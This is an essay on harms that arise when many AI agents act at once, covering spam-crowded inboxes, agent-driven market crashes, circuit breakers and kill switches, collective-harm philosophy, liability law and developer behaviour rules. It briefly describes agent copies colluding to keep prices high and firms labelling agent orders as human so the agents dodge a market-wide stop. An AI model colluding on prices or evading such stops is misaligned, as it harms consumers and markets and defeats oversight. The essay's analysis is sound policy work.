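Identity checks can harm people who have done nothing wrong. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, offers a credential to people who let a device scan their eyes. Kenya suspended its sign-ups in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. A credential based on passports would avoid the scans but exclude people without documents. A register of agents could also expose someone who used an agent to report an employer's wrongdoing, unless the register hid owners' names from most people who consulted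 it.

### Pausing a market

A stock exchange knows who its members are and can stop them all at once. In May 2010, a five-second pause in trading ended the fall in E-mini futures. American regulators later added price bands for individual stocks. A large company's share price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

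The prospect of a pause can also make people sell sooner. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7% fall may sell at 6% to avoid getting stuck, and if many investors do this, they trigger the pause. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It seems to have happened in China in January 2016, after the country introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. On 7 January, prices reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. In March 2020, an American rule paused trading on four days after falls of 7%, and the market did not reach the next threshold, a fall of 13%, on any of those days. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without the pauses.

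Studies disagree about whether limits on single shares have a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach the limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites a study of 345 Taiwanese shares in 1998 and 1999 that found the effect at the upper limit but only weak evidence of it at the lower. Another study, of 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000, found it at both limits, while one of Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse instead. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found evidence against a magnet effect, as trading calmed down when shares approached their limits, especially when they were falling. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the events of January 2016, because an investor who can't sell one share can still raise money by selling another, whereas a market-wide halt stops her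 from selling any.

Price bands may also miss a crash that AI agents cause. When Wang and Saxena added the American bands to their simulated market, the fake report about accounting irregularities never triggered a pause in 300 runs. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the bands fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2%. The bands were more useful in a simulated crash modelled on the one in 2010, where they reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.9%. Without any agents, the fall was 9.2%.

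*Batch auctions* collect orders for a short time and then match them all at a single price. Budish and his co-authors proposed them to end the race for speed. Batch auctions would do little about agents that all sell within four minutes, since each auction would still have too few buyers.

Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The pandemic was disrupting markets at the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about the effects of auctions. Taiwan was using auctions at the time of the two magnet-effect studies, which suggests that auctions don't prevent a rush towards a price limit. Some European exchanges offer batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but firms that profit from speed can avoid the auctions.

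### Rules inside the trading agents

Wang and Saxena had more success with a rule that froze each agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the AI model to respond. The rule cut the average fall after the fake report from about 9.6% to 1.1%, and in the crash modelled on 2010, the agents no longer deepened the fall. The rule also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it stopped a group of 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and a group of 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times.

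A limit on losses can help or do great damage, depending on what happens when an agent reaches it. In a simulated crash modelled on the one in 2010, an agent that stopped trading after losing 3% no longer deepened the crash. If an agent instead sold its shares on reaching its limit, as many investors' stop-loss orders do, the sale pushed other agents past their own limits. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, these sales made the price fall by more than half.

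Regulators already require similar controls on conventional trading programs. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found that none had a loss or position limit outside the AI model.

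Kohli tested ways to reduce simultaneous selling by agents that manage people's savings, in a simulation where the agents held 5% of the market. The table shows how each measure changed the fall in share prices that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Measure | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI companies | about 0% |
| Add a lot of random variation to each agent's opinions | +12% |
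| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' combined trading when it gets too high | −35% |
| Give agents different risk settings | −52% |
| Spread trades, cap trading and vary settings | −63% |

The random variation made agents trade far more often, which cost their clients money. The combination of three measures had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing a tenth of the market, the combination reduced the extra fall they caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though the second figure is very uncertain. Giving agents different settings helped most when they followed rules that cap volatility, and slowing their trading helped most when they followed rules that sell after a loss.

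The cap on combined trading is the only measure in the table that acts directly on the total. It took effect when the agents' orders passed 20% of a normal day's trading, and then limited them to 10%. When used alone, the cap was in force on about 15% of days. This fell to 0.7% when the agents also spread their trades and had different settings.

To apply the cap, somebody has to add up orders from competing platforms. Kohli suggests a method that reveals only the total, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

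*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) puts more weight on differences between the AI systems themselves. In its model, markets become fragile once traders interpret information too similarly, even if their interpretations are not identical. In Kohli's model, by contrast, more varied opinions did little to help the market as a whole. Neither model establishes how real AI agents would behave, and Kohli's includes no other traders who try to profit from the agents. If hedge funds knew that agents would be selling for the next five days, they could sell first.

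### A market-wide stop for AI trading

Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that simulations could explore whether markets need "circuit breakers or kill switches" to stop AI trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a meltdown. Simulations could also test whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. She presented these as questions to study and did not announce any rule. She doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

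An exchange can already stop all trading. To stop only AI agents, it would need a way to identify their orders. If it relied on firms to label them, a firm would have a reason to label an agent's orders as a person's so that the agent could keep trading in a crisis.

A selective stop could also remove buyers. In Wang and Saxena's market, the traders who bought cheap shares were not AI agents, so freezing the agents helped. If AI agents become important market makers, a rule that stops them all could cause the same shortage of buyers as in May 2010.

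### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it acts on | How agents or owners can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per message | Total | Use a channel without the charge |
| Computing puzzle | Total | Hijack computers |
| Refundable deposit | Total, if readers adjust it | Run fake inboxes to win deposits back |
| Tax on electricity | Total computing, not harm | Move the computing abroad |
| Cap per sender | Each agent | Open more accounts |
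| Cap per recipient | Total | Compete to be first |
| Register or signature | Each agent | Pose as a person |
| Personhood credential | Each person | Rent other people's credentials |
| Trading pause | Total | Sell before it starts |
| Freeze inside each agent | Each agent, in response to the market price | Use an agent without it |
| Slower or more varied selling | Each agent | Sell before the slower agents |

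Measures that act on each agent are much more promising in trading than in email. If a thousand agents sell their shares over a week instead of in four minutes, they may do little damage, even though they sell just as many. Emails from ten thousand programs take up just as much of the managers' time when they are spread over the day.

Owners of trading agents also have less reason to cheat than email senders do. Selling in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes lost the owners money, whereas an email sender makes more money by avoiding a cap that others obey.

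### Who can afford the rules

All of these measures could favour large firms. When AOL introduced paid delivery, EFF's *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* warned that nonprofits and small businesses might find their email increasingly unreliable. AOL and Yahoo later promised EFF that they would keep their free lists of trusted senders.

A charge per message is the same for firms of any size, but it favours expensive products. With the 9.8-cent charge, an agent that makes $20 per sale breaks even if one message in 200 leads to a sale. A firm that makes $10,000 per sale can bother 100,000 people for each sale. A refundable deposit is fairer to a small agent whose messages people want, but it ties up money. An iLands agent that started with $5 could have only ten 50-cent deposits outstanding at a time.

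Fixed costs are harder on small senders. If registering an agent costs $500 a year, a firm that sends a million messages a year pays a twentieth of a cent per message, while one that sends a hundred pays $5. Identity checks can have the same effect without any fee if websites accept signatures from a few well-known AI companies and block everyone else. Faivre and Cen note that small firms already know how to file taxes, so taxes may be easier for them to cope with. Caps can favour small users, since a limit of six grant applications a year doesn't affect a scientist who writes two.

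Exempting small senders, for example by making each firm's first twenty messages a day free, would help a freelancer who writes to a few possible clients. It would also exempt all ten thousand sales programs, which send only five messages a day each, so the managers would still get fifty emails a day.

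## Who is responsible when each agent does little harm

The owner of each of the ten thousand sales programs can truthfully say that switching it off would hardly help, because each manager would get an average of 49.995 emails a day instead of 50. This makes it hard to see who has done wrong, although the managers together lose 139 hours a day.

### The harmless torturers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case he called the harmless torturers. Julia Nefsky gives a simplified version in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A thousand torturers each turn a dial one notch, which raises the electric current running through a victim. The victim can't feel the difference a single notch makes, but a thousand notches leave him in agony. Each torturer can say that his own notch made the victim's suffering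 no worse.

Hardly anyone accepts that excuse, but it is difficult to explain what is wrong with it. One of Parfit's explanations was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky objects that this doesn't settle which acts belong to the set, so a torturer whose notch changed nothing can say that the other 999 did the harm.

In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew that explanation. He imagined that lightning, rather than other torturers, had already half-primed the machine. Pressing the button would have the same effect, so he thought the moral objection to pressing it must also be the same, and must therefore rest on what the single act does.

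Part of the email case is easier than this, because each email takes ten seconds of a manager's time, a small loss but one the manager can notice. A program that sends five emails a day uses up about five hours of other people's time a year, and its owner should weigh that against any good the emails do. The puzzle is harder when managers stop opening strangers' mail altogether, because no single email seems to cause that.

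### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that such acts usually carry a small chance of doing a lot of harm. A butcher might order 25 chickens after every 25 sales, rather than one after each sale. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, in which case staying away would have spared 25 chickens. Her expected effect is therefore one chicken. The same holds for a batch of any size T, since she has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens.

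Suppose a million emails go to a group of managers, who will all stop opening strangers' mail once the total reaches some limit. If they stop, it will cost them and the senders a combined $50,000. If the limit is equally likely to be any number up to a million, each email has a one in a million chance of being the one that reaches it, so its expected harm is five cents. If an email is worth two cents to its sender and reader together, then on Kagan's reasoning the sender shouldn't send it.

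The result depends heavily on what the sender knows. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew exactly 66 other people were buying chickens could buy the 67th without doing harm. Likewise, if everyone knew the limit was 800,000 and a million emails were coming, the expected harm of each email would be zero, even though the emails together would ruin the channel. If a sender knew instead that the limit was between 990,000 and 999,999, the expected harm of one email would be $5.

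Kagan thinks the torturers' case is impossible as described. If someone asks the victim after each notch whether he is in pain, he will say no at first and yes by the end. His answer has to change at some notch, and that notch must have made a difference he could feel.

Nefsky disagrees. According to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023), she thinks any thresholds in such cases are vague, so one more tiny contribution never makes the difference. Kagan's argument resembles the ancient paradox about which grain turns some sand into a heap, and Nefsky thinks philosophers have to solve that paradox before they can use it to prove anything. The blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) replies that a vague word can describe a precise quantity. That seems right for email, because a manager either opens the next email or doesn't, even if it is vague whether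 she still trusts her inbox.

Nefsky's second objection doesn't depend on vagueness. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she compares Ms Lavish, who often drives her large car for fun, with Ms Green, who seldom drives but occasionally goes hiking in the woods. If a trip by each woman produces the same emissions and the same pleasure, the expected-harm approach has to treat both trips as wrong or both as acceptable. Nefsky finds neither result plausible. A defender of Kagan could answer that Lavish still does far more harm over a year.

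*The Problem of Collective Impact* (Nefsky, 2016) proposes that an act can help to bring about a result even if it makes no difference. On this view, people have a duty to hold back often enough, though not on every occasion. This duty fits a firm that emails strangers every minute, but ten thousand owners who each send five emails a day could all think they already hold back often enough.

Venkatesh points out a problem that would remain even if Kagan were right about thresholds. Sometimes a person's refusal makes no difference because someone else will take their place, as when one chemist turns down a job developing weapons and another accepts it. In a free-entry channel, a sender who holds back makes room for others, so the expected harm of sending is close to zero. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for individual duties in a crowded market, and it is a good reason to look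 for someone who can change the total.

### Owners, platforms and developers

An agent's owner controls its instructions and budget and can switch it off, but she usually doesn't know how many other agents are writing to the same people. The *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, the main U.S. law on commercial email, probably makes her responsible for emails her agent sent that she never saw. Under the definitions in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7702*, a person *initiates* an email by originating, transmitting or procuring it, and several people can initiate the same one. Procuring includes paying or inducing someone else to send it, according to Practical Law, a legal reference service.

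But the Act does little about crowding. PolicyRisk's *CAN-SPAM Act & Commercial Email Regulation* (2026) notes that the Act does not prohibit spam. Senders must avoid false headers and deceptive subject lines, give a postal address and honour requests to stop within ten business days. Fines can reach $53,088 per email, but the ten thousand programs could obey every rule and still send 50,000 emails a day. Recipients have a right to refuse more email only "from the same source", so a manager would have to opt out of each program separately. At five seconds each, ten thousand requests would take her about 14 hours. She can't sue under the Act either, because only internet providers and government agencies can.

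European Union rules generally require consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, which limits the total volume of such email much more effectively. But member states can set looser rules for email to companies, so a purchasing manager may have less protection at work than at home.

A platform such as iLands has much more information than an agent's owner. It can count the emails its agents send, see how many go to the same person, and limit all the agents at once. The company could have limited the emails even if nobody directed them, so the founder's statement that nobody did doesn't settle whether the company was responsible.

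CAN-SPAM exempts *routine conveyance*, which roughly means handling an email automatically when another person has chosen the recipients. An ordinary email provider clearly qualifies, but an agent platform may not if its own software picked the recipients. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, takes a fairly broad view of who initiates an email. It has warned that even someone who runs a mailing list could be liable for forwarding a member's commercial email by hand. It is unclear how a court would treat a platform whose agents find strangers to write to.

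A model's developer knows little about any one email but a lot about how the model tends to behave. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer may also notice patterns across many platforms. It loses most of this knowledge, and most of its control over the model, when people download the model and, as Hadfield and Koh note, modify it as they like. A developer would rarely count as an initiator under CAN-SPAM, because it neither sends the emails nor pays anyone to send them.

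The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning certain serious risks that can spread at scale. But the accompanying code of practice singles out four risks that are very different from crowded inboxes: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

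Pricing law has gone further towards holding the supplier of shared software responsible. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, bans people from using or distributing a *common pricing algorithm* as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans them from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. The definition covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. If two petrol stations gave the same language model each other's prices, the model might well meet this definition. But the stations would probably not break this law without an agreement or coercion, even if drivers paid three cents a litre more.

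In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court also found that sharing software was not enough to establish liability. It rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. Hammond and colleagues say more work is needed on liability for harms that no single AI system causes. Reid and colleagues recognise that some risks from AI agents are not the responsibility of any existing organisation.

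### One rule for many copies

The developer's choice has a noticeable effect. Suppose 4,000 of the ten thousand sales programs run on one model, and its developer limits each to one unsolicited email a day instead of five. Each manager then gets 16 fewer emails a day, and together the managers save about 44 hours. An owner who made the same change to one program would save them 40 seconds in total. Because the developer is in effect setting a policy for all 4,000 programs, it can't excuse itself by saying that its decision makes no difference.

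This is a good argument for giving developers some responsibility, but others are better placed to enforce some limits. A copy of the model emailing a manager has no record of how many emails the other copies have sent her, but an email provider or agent platform can count them. Developers are better placed to set rules that don't require a count, such as not writing again to someone who hasn't replied.

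Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so "consistent mistakes compound". It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to consider "what response policy would be best overall". This resembles the argument about policies, but Anthropic applies it mainly to requests that a few people might misuse. The owners of the sales programs all have honest aims, and the harm comes from their number. Claude might still reach the right answer if it took the managers' time into account, but the test doesn't set a number at which it should stop.

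The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out "targeted or scaled exclusion" and manipulation. It also included guidance on limiting the side effects of a single agent's actions during a task, but that guidance did not limit what many agents do together.

### Reasoning about copies of oneself

An agent might also hold back without a specific rule if it took its copies into account. Suppose 9,900 identical agents share the crowded channel from the earlier model, where each message costs a fifth of a cent. If each sends 909 messages a day, they send nine million in total and each makes about $16. If each sends 10,000, they send 99 million and make nothing.

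An agent that takes the others' choices as fixed will send more than 909 messages, because an extra message is still profitable. But if all the agents have the same model, instructions and information, the reasoning that leads one to send 10,000 will lead the rest to do the same. On this argument, each should choose as if choosing for all of them, and send 909. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument about people in 1983 and called it *superrationality*. Philosophers who think a choice should depend only on what it causes reject the argument, since one agent's decision doesn't cause the others'.

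Parfit warned that asking "What if everyone did that?" can be disastrous if it means ignoring what other people will do. But it is reasonable to predict that exact copies of an agent will all do the same thing. The prediction is less reliable for real agents, which have different owners and instructions, and even a different name can lead two copies to choose differently. Hadfield and Koh describe another way for agents to cooperate, which is to read each other's code and base their own choices on it.

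Cooperation among copies can also hurt everyone else. Two copies that set prices for rival petrol stations would conclude that both should charge the high price. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company might profit from selling agents that keep prices high, which they call "backdoor collusion". In the email case, the volume that earns senders the most is still far too high for readers. An agent that chooses for all its copies therefore needs to consider the people affected by the copies as well as the copies' owners.

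### Objections to relying on developers

Customers who want more volume can switch to a rival model, and many probably would, according to the selection argument. The effect of a developer's rule therefore depends on what the alternatives cost. The volume would fall by about half if switching doubled the cost of a message, but it would hardly change if an unrestrained model were just as cheap.

Developers may also profit from volume. If one earned a tenth of a cent per message, cutting the total from 99 million to nine million would cost it $90,000 a day. The developer might also sell the managers an agent to filter the extra email. A rule that bound all developers would at least protect one that limited its agents' messages from losing customers to the others, though the rule would be hard to enforce against models that people run on their own computers.

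A few companies could also end up deciding which kinds of commerce are acceptable. A ban on unsolicited offers would favour firms that already have customers over new firms that need to find them. A developer with its own shop or advertising business might choose rules that suit that business. Limits on the number of messages are harder to abuse in this way than judgements about which offers deserve attention, especially if each recipient sets her own limit and her email provider keeps count. Developers would then only have to train their models to respect those limits.
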